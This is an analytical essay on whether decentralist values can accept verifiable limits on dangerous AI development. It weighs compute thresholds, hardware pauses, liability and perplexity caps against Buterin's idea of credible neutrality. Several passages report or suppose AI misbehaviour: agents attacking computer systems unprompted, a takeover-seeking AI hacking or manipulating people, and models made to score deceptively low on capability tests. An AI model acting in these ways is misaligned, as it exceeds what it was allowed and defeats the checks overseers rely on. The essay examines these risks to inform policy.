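# Whether decentralist values can accept verifiable limits on dangerous AI development

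## What the dispute is about and the ideas it rests on

Decentralists hold that many independent people and groups should share control over important technology, so that no government or company can decide alone how everyone else may use it. They disagree about whether to accept enforceable limits on artificial intelligence (AI). A growing number of researchers, politicians and heads of AI companies want to limit the most dangerous development, which would do little unless somebody can check that developers comply and stop those who do not. Some decentralists, prominently Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would accept such a limit if the rules favour nobody, several independent parties must act together to enforce them, and developers can prove compliance without exposing private work. Hardliners reject every enforceable limit on AI development because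 they expect capture, meaning that governments or large firms will take over the rule or its enforcer and use it for their own ends.

Suppose a law forbids anyone to train an AI model above a given size until outside experts have checked the developer's safety measures. A programmer who runs a small project and gives her models away trains nothing near that threshold, and she may even agree that the largest models are dangerous. But she worries about what enforcing the law requires: a record of who owns the specialised chips, someone able to cut developers off from them, and officials who could lower the threshold next year until it covers her work. A supporter would answer that without these things the law binds only the developers who would have behaved well anyway. Both points are sound, and it remains an open question whether enforcement can be strong enough to stop a dangerous project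 without also creating the power to stop hers.

She may also suspect the motives behind the law, since a rule that only a few well-connected firms can satisfy would shut out their competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues against that suspicion by citing people with no commercial interest. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. That is decent evidence that the worry is sincere. It is less relevant to whether firms will capture the rule, because dishonest people can still gain control of a rule that honest people wrote.

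### Who the decentralists are

The label "decentralist" covers several groups that do not always agree. The cypherpunks were programmers who gathered around a mailing list in the early 1990s and argued that people should protect their privacy with encryption instead of waiting for laws to do it. Cryptocurrency developers build payment and contract systems that have no central operator. Open-source programmers publish code that anyone may read, change and pass on. Advocates of open-weight models want the same for AI, with anyone able to download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run or modify the model. Some libertarians reach similar conclusions from political philosophy, with no particular interest in software.

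They share three commitments, and an enforceable limit is in tension with each. One is permissionless use, the idea that nobody should have to ask before running a program or building on it. A rule that makes people pass checks before training requires permission by definition, though with a high threshold most people would never need to ask. Another is privacy, which the checks could compromise because an inspector who can see enough to confirm that a project is harmless can probably also see its data and methods.

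The right to leave is the decentralist commitment hardest to reconcile with a limit. Open-source programmers who dislike how a project's managers run it can copy the code and continue without them, and this threat keeps the managers accountable. Citizens can sometimes do the same by moving to another country. But a limit on dangerous AI does little if people can escape it by moving, so its supporters have to remove that option, at least for the largest projects. A decentralist who accepts such a limit gives up, for some activities, the protection that usually makes authority tolerable, and will want another protection in its place.

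Introducing what it calls AI Futures, OpenAI describes two ways of getting the balance of power wrong: a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people, and one in which individuals lack broad access to, and control over, the tools they use. Spreading technology widely, as decentralists favour, is a good remedy for the second but may well make the first worse unless defences improve at the same time.

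### Why limits usually aim at computing power

Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute, which means processing power and, by extension, the chips that supply it. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them and send them across a border in seconds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues for checking compute because chips are physical objects. The most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. The chips sit in large clusters and data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors can count the chips and measure their speed. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a verification scheme needs the cooperation of relatively few firms.

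The unit in which people measure a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total for a run is a multiplication:

number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run really achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 50,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about what a leading AI chip of 2023 could do. Run them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

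50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the law in the example set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, this run would cross it on about the 58th day. The programmer with eight such chips, at the same utilisation, would need nearly a thousand years to reach it. For a decentralist, this gap is the best argument for a compute threshold, because it means a rule can apply to a handful of giant projects and leave everyone else alone. The argument assumes that danger increases with the size of the training run, and that large runs stay in large buildings instead of spreading over many smaller sites. Later developments could make either assumption false.

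A chokepoint is a place in a system where whoever controls it can stop everyone else, and the supply of advanced chips is one of the clearest in modern industry. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls compute "excludable" and notes that this would let regulators tie verification to enforcement. It also concedes that this property makes compute contested, because some governments already use export controls to keep key hardware from other countries. Hardliners see these controls as a preview of what governments would do with any stronger means of control.

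### Four things that the debate runs together

People who argue about "AI regulation" often have different parts of it in mind. The same parts are easier to see in a speed limit.

The number on the sign stands for the rule, which in the example is that no run may pass 10²⁶ FLOP without outside checks. The camera stands for verification, which means finding out whether people keep the rule. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board adds the demanding condition that checking should not compromise the security of the system or the developer's proprietary information. Enforcement is whatever penalizes a breach or makes it impossible, such as a fine or a device that cuts the engine. Discretion is the freedom to choose when and on whom to use that power, as when an officer waves one driver through and pulls over the next, or a council changes the number on the sign.

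Real institutions combine these parts in different ways. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency verify what states do with nuclear material, but the agency cannot itself punish a state that cheats. US stock exchanges have considerable enforcement power but very little discretion over one use of it, because trading halts automatically when a leading share index falls by a preset percentage. So an institution can check without coercing, or coerce without much choice about when to do so.

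Those combinations might not survive in AI. The Board describes a scheme in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. This is mostly verification, but the Board observes that the same arrangement could support a licensing system, in which only certified developers would get access. The only change needed would be a decision to refuse some of the notices. The Board presents the possibility of moving from verification to licensing as an advantage, while the hardliner fears it.

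Decentralists who would accept a limit therefore work mostly on two of the four parts. They want verification that exposes very little and enforcement that gives nobody much discretion. Three tools come up repeatedly.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a colour-blind man has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green, and he doubts that they differ. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks a friend whether he swapped them. A friend who sees the colours can always answer correctly, while one who is guessing has less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. After enough rounds, the man is convinced that the balls differ, but he hasn't learned which is red. Similarly, a developer might prove that a recorded training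 run stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP while keeping the model and its data secret. The proof covers only what was recorded, so it cannot rule out a second run on undisclosed chips.

Attestation is a signed report from a chip about what it is or what it has run. It works much like the sealed recorder in a lorry, which logs the driver's hours so that an inspector doesn't have to take the driver's word. A chip that can attest carries a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the chip signed the report and that nobody has altered it since. In both cases, the inspector has to trust the manufacturer and the seal. Recent AI chips already have a related feature, confidential computing, which lets a developer and an evaluator run code they have both reviewed on inputs they keep private from each other. The Board doubts that this would withstand every attack a state could mount.

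A k-of-n signature is an approval that counts only if at least k of n named parties sign. For example, a club uses a 2-of-3 scheme if two of its three officers must sign each cheque. A higher k makes the power to approve harder to misuse, but also makes a justified use easier to block. With five signers and k = 3, misuse takes three signers, and three refusals can block any use. With k = 4, misuse takes four signers, but two refusals are enough to block a justified use. These numbers assume that the signers are independent, since five officials who answer to the same minister are effectively one signer.

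Proofs and attestations help with verification, and requiring shared signatures limits what any one party can decide alone. The power to enforce has to come from elsewhere, such as a court, a chip supplier or a mechanism inside the hardware.

### The proposals of late 2026

The question became pressing in the autumn of 2026, when people who could bring about limits began to ask for them. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, though not a halt. Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate,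 and an attempt at a global arrangement would follow. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. This traditional kind of verification lets trusted people see nearly everything, whereas the cryptographic tools are meant to show them almost nothing.

Three more statements appeared on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI improving itself, but still called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic began with a voluntary wait of 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing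 to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found that figure.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They favoured measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) had proposed this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and others in the industry dispute it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the two executives did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026),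 in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh on a proposal offered as a starting point, but it does contain only part of a rule and no arrangements for checking or enforcing it.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement does not set a penalty for breaching any of them.

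Decentralists have reason to care who would hold discretion under these plans. Amodei wants legislation, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected in September that the man proposing to set the industry's pace ran its leading company. Burnham, the prime minister, said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, but this won't reassure people who distrust elected governments with that role. In the parliamentary transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he also urged developers to focus on "how we concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", but did not say who would decide which actors are good.

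## Why some decentralists want a limit, and on what conditions

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) was enthusiastic about technology but cared about its direction as well as its speed. He argued that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that companies pursuing profit will not pick those out on their own. He called his programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralized or differential. It aims to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as a vaccine that any hospital could make from published instructions, or software that is very hard to hack. Buterin was not yet asking for a limit on AI. His programme included no strategy for slowing dangerous work, and he warned that delaying technology by even a decade would do enormous harm.

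Critics who worry about AI safety replied that d/acc was a good plan if we had fifty years to carry it out. But if AI matches humans in three years and far surpasses them three years later, they argued, the defences won't be ready, so someone must also slow the dangerous work. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) found this the most compelling objection to his earlier essay. He still thought superintelligence might be fifty years away, but he set out what regulation he would support if it were only five.

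### Why decentralization depends on defence

Buterin bases his case for a limit on his central claim that free societies do well where defence is easy and badly where attack is easy. If designing a dangerous virus becomes much easier than protecting a city from one, spreading that ability widely means that more people might use it, and sooner or later somebody probably will. Frightened people may then turn to whoever offers to protect them, and a protector strong enough to disarm everyone else has little reason to step down. So decentralists who spread AI without improving defences might prevent the dictatorship they fear but bring about a catastrophe or a different dictatorship.

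In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin compared island powers, which are secure enough to value freedom and trade, with the peoples of the Mongolian steppe, who had to conquer or be conquered. The history is pretty loose, since plenty of islands have had despots. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people accept more authority when they feel threatened, which is much easier to believe.

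Someone could use the same reasoning to justify putting a single trusted authority in charge. Buterin rejects this because the authority is often the source of the danger. He says that research funding from major governments may have led to the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. The first claim is unproven, as he acknowledges by saying "may". The second is a better example because it shows how a central authority's mistake can mislead everyone at once.

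He doesn't want to hold technology back indefinitely either. He expects any general slowdown to fail eventually because whoever cheats gets ahead, although he grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far. His view still allows for a limit that gives defenders more time. He expects that an AI trying to take over would hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and defenders can prepare for all of these if they have long enough.

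### Liability before limits

Buterin has two doubts about ordinary safety regulation. One is that lawmakers fit it too closely to current technology. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune (adapt from an existing model with further training). Many opponents called the bill a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because even Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, probably fell below the threshold. But by the time he wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. Developers were also starting to spend more on running models and less on training them, which a threshold on training costs would miss.

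The same problem affects the compute threshold in the earlier example. A fixed number will probably be out of date within a few years, but an official who can update it has the discretion that worries the programmer.

His other doubt is about militaries. He thinks they are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, yet a government writing safety rules would by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. Whether militaries are the most likely cause is debatable, since the agents that attacked computer systems in 2026 came from OpenAI, a private company. But his point about exemptions applies to private companies too, because they could become exempt by becoming military contractors.

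Buterin's first resort is therefore liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible. He would start with users, who decide what an AI does. Users who might have to pay for damage will want AI that follows their intentions closely, and he thinks such tools are much safer than AI that acts for itself. Making users liable also gives companies less reason to keep their models closed, check customers' identities or shut out whole regions.

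The usual objection to holding users liable is that many are anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is neither, but he accepts that someone with more money should also be liable. That could be the deployer, who offers the AI as a service, or the developer, who built it. He describes this as a tax on control, under which people may build things they don't control, but those who keep control must use some of it for the public's purposes. A programmer who gives her models away would presumably owe less than a company that keeps its models to itself. That appeals to decentralists, but it could also reward a developer for releasing a dangerous model that nobody can take back.

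His most original suggestion is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable as well. If an AI hacked a laboratory and used its machines to make a pathogen, the laboratory would have to pay for part of the harm. Anyone with equipment worth hijacking would then have a reason to secure it, so the rule would help build the defences that d/acc needs.

Liability suits decentralists because nobody has to ask permission or open their records before any harm has happened. But it works only if the person at fault can pay and a court can reach them. Buterin concedes that it does nothing about militaries and others who are above the law. Liability also can't compensate anyone for human extinction. And a developer who expects to go bankrupt after any large disaster has little reason to care how large it is.

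If something stronger proved necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need regular signatures from several international bodies to keep running. He would not use this soft pause until AI showed signs of causing a catastrophe, so it is quite different from slowing AI down today.

He drew that distinction in December 2025, after US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) reports that Buterin thought preparing for a deep cut later would be better than merely slowing down at once. Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* adds that he worried limits on large sites could harm smaller, decentralized ones. Eleven months later,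 *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reported that Buterin backed slowing the data-centre race. He may have changed his mind, but the outline of the long essay on AI that he published later that month includes no such proposal, so his reply to Sanders is the safer guide to his position.

### The quarrel over a trusted laboratory

That essay answered Scott Alexander, whose *Against SURA* had drawn several replies in early November 2026. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for the view that companies and countries worried about AI should stop building it even if their rivals carry on, and that worried employees should quit. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but disagrees with much of it. Alexander's first choice is Plan A, a global pause. He thinks a pause probably won't happen, so much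 of the hope for a good outcome depends on Plan C, a fallback in which the companies that take safety most seriously stay ahead. If those companies stopped, or their best people left, Plan C would be weaker.

Decker (2026) gives an economic reason to agree in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the start-up Mechanize. Precautions such as closer monitoring or a delayed training run are expensive, and Decker argues that a company can take them only if it has a lead. If the leaders paused alone, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

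Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, disagrees, though with only "medium confidence". As he describes Plan C, the careful companies widen their lead as much as they can, then agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous. They use the pause to make one AI safe and release it just before their rivals catch up. He sees no practical difference between this and an open bid for dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves good race ahead to stop those they consider bad. He cites an older essay in which Alexander praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right. A race for a decisive lead fails that test, because it works equally well for anyone who wins.

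Buterin also said that if several laboratories followed Plan C at once, each might see faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). The pressure to stay ahead would encourage secrecy, and a small circle of executives, advisers and officials would then make the decisions about AI.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) includes Alexander's answer. He repeats that he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, one among the most careful companies. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't see why the better side should surrender, any more than a country should scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace responds by imagining drug cartels arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arming to overthrow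 it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stopped the cartels, Pace suggests, it would hardly reward the citizens.

Alexander is right that stopping unilaterally can hand the lead to someone worse. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests reducing that risk by having one company pause first, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if the others don't follow.

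But the comparison with nuclear disarmament leaves out timing. To have Plan C ready if bargaining fails, a company has to build its lead beforehand, which gives rivals a reason to doubt that it wants a pause. Plan C should also alarm any decentralist, since it gives one laboratory, or a few, more power than anyone else has. Hardliners who defeat every limit may well get something like Plan C anyway. A limit that bound everyone would be closer to what both Buterin and Alexander want, and would make most of their quarrel unnecessary.

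Without such a limit, Buterin looks to open-weight models as a counterweight. He sympathizes with the laboratories in China and elsewhere that release them, and finds it hard to take seriously the charge that they are "distillation attackers", meaning that they train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his argument that published weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. He also doubted that national schemes for sharing AI's profits would give people in other countries an enforceable claim. The difficulty with publishing weights is that nobody can recall them. If a model turned out to help attackers more than defenders, the only control left would be over the compute needed to run it.

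Another of his ideas might better suit a model too dangerous to publish. EconoTimes reported that he suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights across jurisdictions so that one organisation could not easily control the full set. If running the model required every part, any holder could stop a model that was misbehaving, but could also demand concessions by threatening to stop a useful one. The scheme would fail if one holder copied the other parts.

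### The conditions he sets

Buterin wants any limit to apply equally to everyone. He contrasts this with export controls, which are based on the assumption that "our side" is trustworthy and the other side isn't. He also objects to Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should win the AI race and then force China to accept a cap on its computers. He thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power.

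Equal treatment rules out an exemption for militaries, but he doesn't trust a law to prevent one. He would rather build the shutdown into the hardware, so that a single approval keeps every chip running and officials have no practical way to exempt anyone. Random inspections could check that chips had the mechanism, but a military that could order its own chips might have them made without it.

Buterin would also keep the limit away from consumer devices. A cut of 90–99% doesn't require controlling every laptop or forcing small countries to take part. He expects people to resist extending the scheme to consumer hardware because going online every week for a signature would be a nuisance. A pause would probably still stop the programmer from the earlier example, because her eight chips are the kind that leading laboratories use, whereas the compute threshold would not affect her. His refusal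 to make exceptions protects her from favouritism, but it also rules out an exception for small projects.

Finally, the effect has to be temporary. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. If he is right, a limit that exempts consumer devices would stop working around then. Defences would have to be ready by that time, or people would start asking for controls on laptops too. A deep cut in compute would also slow the AI that defenders use, so the delay would help them less than its length suggests. The pause would end after a year or two, but the mechanism would stay in the chips.

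It is much less clear how many other decentralists share these conditions. In 2023 Buterin ran polls on three platforms about a technology too dangerous for everyone to use freely, asking whether people would prefer a monopoly on it or a ten-year delay. Whichever monopolist he named, respondents overwhelmingly chose the delay. This result fits the demand for equal footing, but both options restricted the technology, so the polls can't show that respondents would accept a restriction if they could refuse one.

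Liability has wider appeal, and Buterin notes that libertarian-leaning economists often support it. He also describes many decentralists who want to spread AI widely but give too little attention to defence, including some who use the d/acc label but describe their focus as "OFFENSE". These decentralists have little reason to accept a limit meant to give defence time to catch up.

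## Credible neutrality as a test for rules on AI

In 2025, Buterin asked for a limit that would apply equally to everyone, but a rule can be worded that way and still favour somebody. Buterin (2020) set a stricter standard for cryptocurrencies and other systems that make decisions for large groups. It calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular.

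A mechanism, in this sense, is a procedure that turns what many people do or say into a decision, and ideally gives them a reason to take part honestly. Auctions and elections are examples. Another is the rule by which Ethereum once paid 2 ETH, its own currency, to anyone who mined a block, which meant using computing power to add the next batch of transactions to the shared record. Buterin considers this rule neutral, but he doesn't consider it neutral to pay Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code, even if Bob deserves them. Similarly, a website's rule is neutral if it hides any post that five readers flag, but a rule that hides posts the moderators consider prejudiced requires everyone to trust the moderators.

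### Four rules and two qualifications

The first of Buterin's four rules for designers is not to write specific people or outcomes into the mechanism. If Bob's code is valuable, that should emerge from what users do, much as customers in a market decide which companies survive. Designers should also publish the mechanism's rules and let anyone check that the operator follows them. Private information can stay private, as in an election where observers watch the count without learning how anyone voted. Buterin thinks zero-knowledge proofs, combined with blockchains, can let people check software in the same way.

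He also wants the mechanism to be simple, because a designer with fifty interacting numbers to adjust can probably find settings that produce any result. With only one or two, the designer can still favour a broad group such as the rich, but will struggle to favour a friend. Finally, he wants the mechanism to change rarely. Nobody can say who will benefit from a rule many years after its adoption, whereas someone who rewrites it every year can tailor it to favour particular people each time.

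Buterin describes this uncertainty as a "veil of ignorance". The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls used the veil as a thought experiment, but Buterin is describing real uncertainty, which grows with time and is absent when a rule-maker can already see who will win and lose.

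For a rule's neutrality to be credible, it must also be what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that everyone can see the rule is fair and can see that everyone else sees it too. Suppose two AI companies both think a limit is fair, but each suspects that the other thinks it is rigged. Each then expects the other to cheat and prepares to cheat first, so the limit may collapse even though neither company objects to it. Buterin therefore wants neutrality to be so obvious that a relatively uneducated observer could recognise it in the middle of a hostile propaganda campaign. That standard is hard to meet for a rule about training AI models, because few people understand the subject in any detail.

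Buterin qualifies the idea by adding that a neutral rule must also work. He rejects what he calls neutrality maximalism, the view that people shouldn't do something at all if they can't do it completely neutrally. The major cryptocurrencies treated all miners alike and all developers alike, but they did so for developers by paying them nothing, so the software got too little attention. He also notes that neutrality is never total, because even the payment to miners favours people with access to cheap electricity. A decentralist who insisted on perfect neutrality would have to reject almost any limit on AI, since some developers own far more chips than others.

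The other qualification is that people may adopt an imperfect rule temporarily if they add safeguards. They can cap how much the rule may take, or let it expire unless they explicitly renew it. They can also put it on a separate layer of a system, so that users can abandon that layer together if the rule goes wrong.

This last safeguard suggests a partial answer to a problem with AI limits, which do little if any one developer can leave. Buterin's users must coordinate to leave, so the power to exit belongs to the group more than to each member. An AI limit could work similarly if it lapsed unless, say, two-thirds of the participating countries renewed it. No developer could leave alone, but the limit could not continue against the wishes of most participants. This would protect the programmer who gives her models away less than a right to leave would, because she would need many countries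 to agree with her.

### Five rules compared

The table applies Buterin's four rules to five kinds of limit. The last column lists what somebody would still have to decide.

| Limit | Names nobody | Open to checking | Simple | Rarely changes | Remaining choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks for anyone who trains a model with over 10²⁶ FLOP | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Where to set the number |
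| Licences to train large models, for named firms only | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Which firms to license |
| No exports of advanced chips to listed countries | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Which countries to list |
| A pause that stops all industrial AI chips at once | Good | Fair | Good | Good | When to start and end it |
| No training beyond a set score on a capability test | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Which test and which score |

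The compute threshold names no person or company and contains a single number. Inspectors can count chips, but they need the developer's records to learn how long and how hard the chips ran, so the threshold scores only fair on verifiability. It scores badly on stability because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute, so somebody has to keep lowering the number. Leicht (2026) concludes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree to, but also seem fairly easy to game.

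Licences for named firms fail Buterin's first rule by definition. Anyone could read the list of licensed firms, but they couldn't tell from it why one firm was included and another wasn't. The statute might be short, but officials would weigh many factors in each decision, which would give them as much room for favouritism as fifty adjustable numbers would. The list would also change whenever a firm joined or left. Such licences might still work quite well, because officials can watch six firms more closely than six hundred. Licensing anyone who passed a published test would be much more neutral, though small developers might be unable to afford the test.

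Export bans name countries instead of firms. The lists are public, but outsiders can't easily track a chip after its sale. The rules must define the chips in technical terms as well as list the countries, and both the definitions and the list change with foreign policy. A ban also does nothing about dangerous development in the exporting country, which is a serious gap when the leading American companies are warning about their own models.

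The pause scores best on credible neutrality. It treats every industrial chip alike, and nobody can easily rewrite a mechanism inside hardware that customers already own. Everyone would notice if the chips stopped, although inspectors would still have to look for chips made without the mechanism. But Buterin did not write his rules with emergencies in mind, and they barely cover timing, which can also favour some people over others. A pause that began a week after one company finished a large training run and a week before its rival did would hurt the rival far more, and the people who start the pause might know this.

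A cap on capability limits what people fear, whereas a cap on compute limits only a rough proxy for it. A capability cap doesn't single out any person or company, but how well it meets the other criteria for credible neutrality depends on the test used to measure capability.

A decentralist who finds all five too flawed should compare them with what politicians might do instead. Leicht expects politicians to want to slow AI soon, even if no one has designed a good way to do it. In that case, he thinks they may shut down a laboratory or two, or call in the chief executives and tell them to stop. Either measure would be less neutral than most of the rules in the table, and officials would choose the targets in a hurry.

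### The dispute over perplexity

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 was for a capability cap based partly on perplexity. To measure it, testers give a model text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. (Models really predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose the probabilities for four words were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Perplexity is 1 divided by their geometric mean:

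1 ÷ (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/4)^(1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4

The model had a perplexity of 4, meaning that on average its uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would be 0 for a perfect predictor. A lower loss means better predictions, so a cap on capability means a minimum permitted loss.

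Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict an enormous body of text, and that later methods mainly make use of what it learned there. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Each drop in the score brought new skills, first fluent conversation and most recently results on open mathematical problems. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to go below a common limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. They would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims.

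A limit on perplexity looks fairly neutral, since anyone who reached it would have to stop. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute because a lot of recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit should reflect such gains if they improve pretraining.

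In the best-known reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for things like solving problems and writing working code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

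A third OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, is an even bigger problem for the proposal. It had a loss of about 0.876, against 0.902 for o3, but scored only 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post. A minimum loss of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a cap would not have prevented most of the progress in that period. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would restrict more today. But it would also give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

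Developers can also manipulate loss. Under a cap, they would want a model to look worse on a test than it is, which is easier than the usual concern of making it look better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would assign a probability of zero to any word containing that letter. One such word in the test would make its perplexity infinite, so the model would appear to be far from the limit.

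An auditor would easily spot that trick, but others are harder to judge. For example, a developer might change how its software divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a sentence is 12 bits. If the software divides the sentence into six tokens, the average loss is 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 4. With four tokens, the average is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8, even though the model predicts the sentence equally well. Testers can fix this problem by measuring loss per character. It is less clear what they should do about a developer who has a sound technical reason to train a model on a task other than predicting the next token.

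Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would depend either on the companies' good faith or on competent auditors who could read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal hidden abilities. They think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test. This would help with another of Kaplan's points, that each company currently measures loss with its own code. But if the test were published, developers who wanted a worse score would know which kinds of text to leave out of training. The tester would have to keep the text secret until afterwards, perhaps publishing a cryptographic fingerprint beforehand to prove that nobody had swapped it. The public could eventually check the result, but would have to trust the tester until then.

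Kaplan would rather track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would probably catch more of what matters, but it would also give the rule more adjustable parts, and somebody would have to decide how much each one counts. Tests also become less useful over time. METR's latest assessment of public models is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A cap based on several tests might need a new set every year or so, and Buterin warns against such frequent revision.

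Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, even as proposed, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people to notice the worst cheating and improve the standard over time. They are probably right that a number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. But Pachocki doesn't say who the judge would be, and a decentralist would want to know before agreeing. In practice, the rule would rely heavily on the auditor's judgement, even though having one number makes it look neutral.

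### Equal wording and unequal effects

The compute threshold forbids anyone to run 50,000 chips for 100 days without a check, but it will affect only companies with huge clusters. The novelist Anatole France mocked the law for a similar inequality, because it forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges but burdens only the poor. The threshold instead burdens the companies with the most computing power, which seems acceptable if large runs are the dangerous ones.

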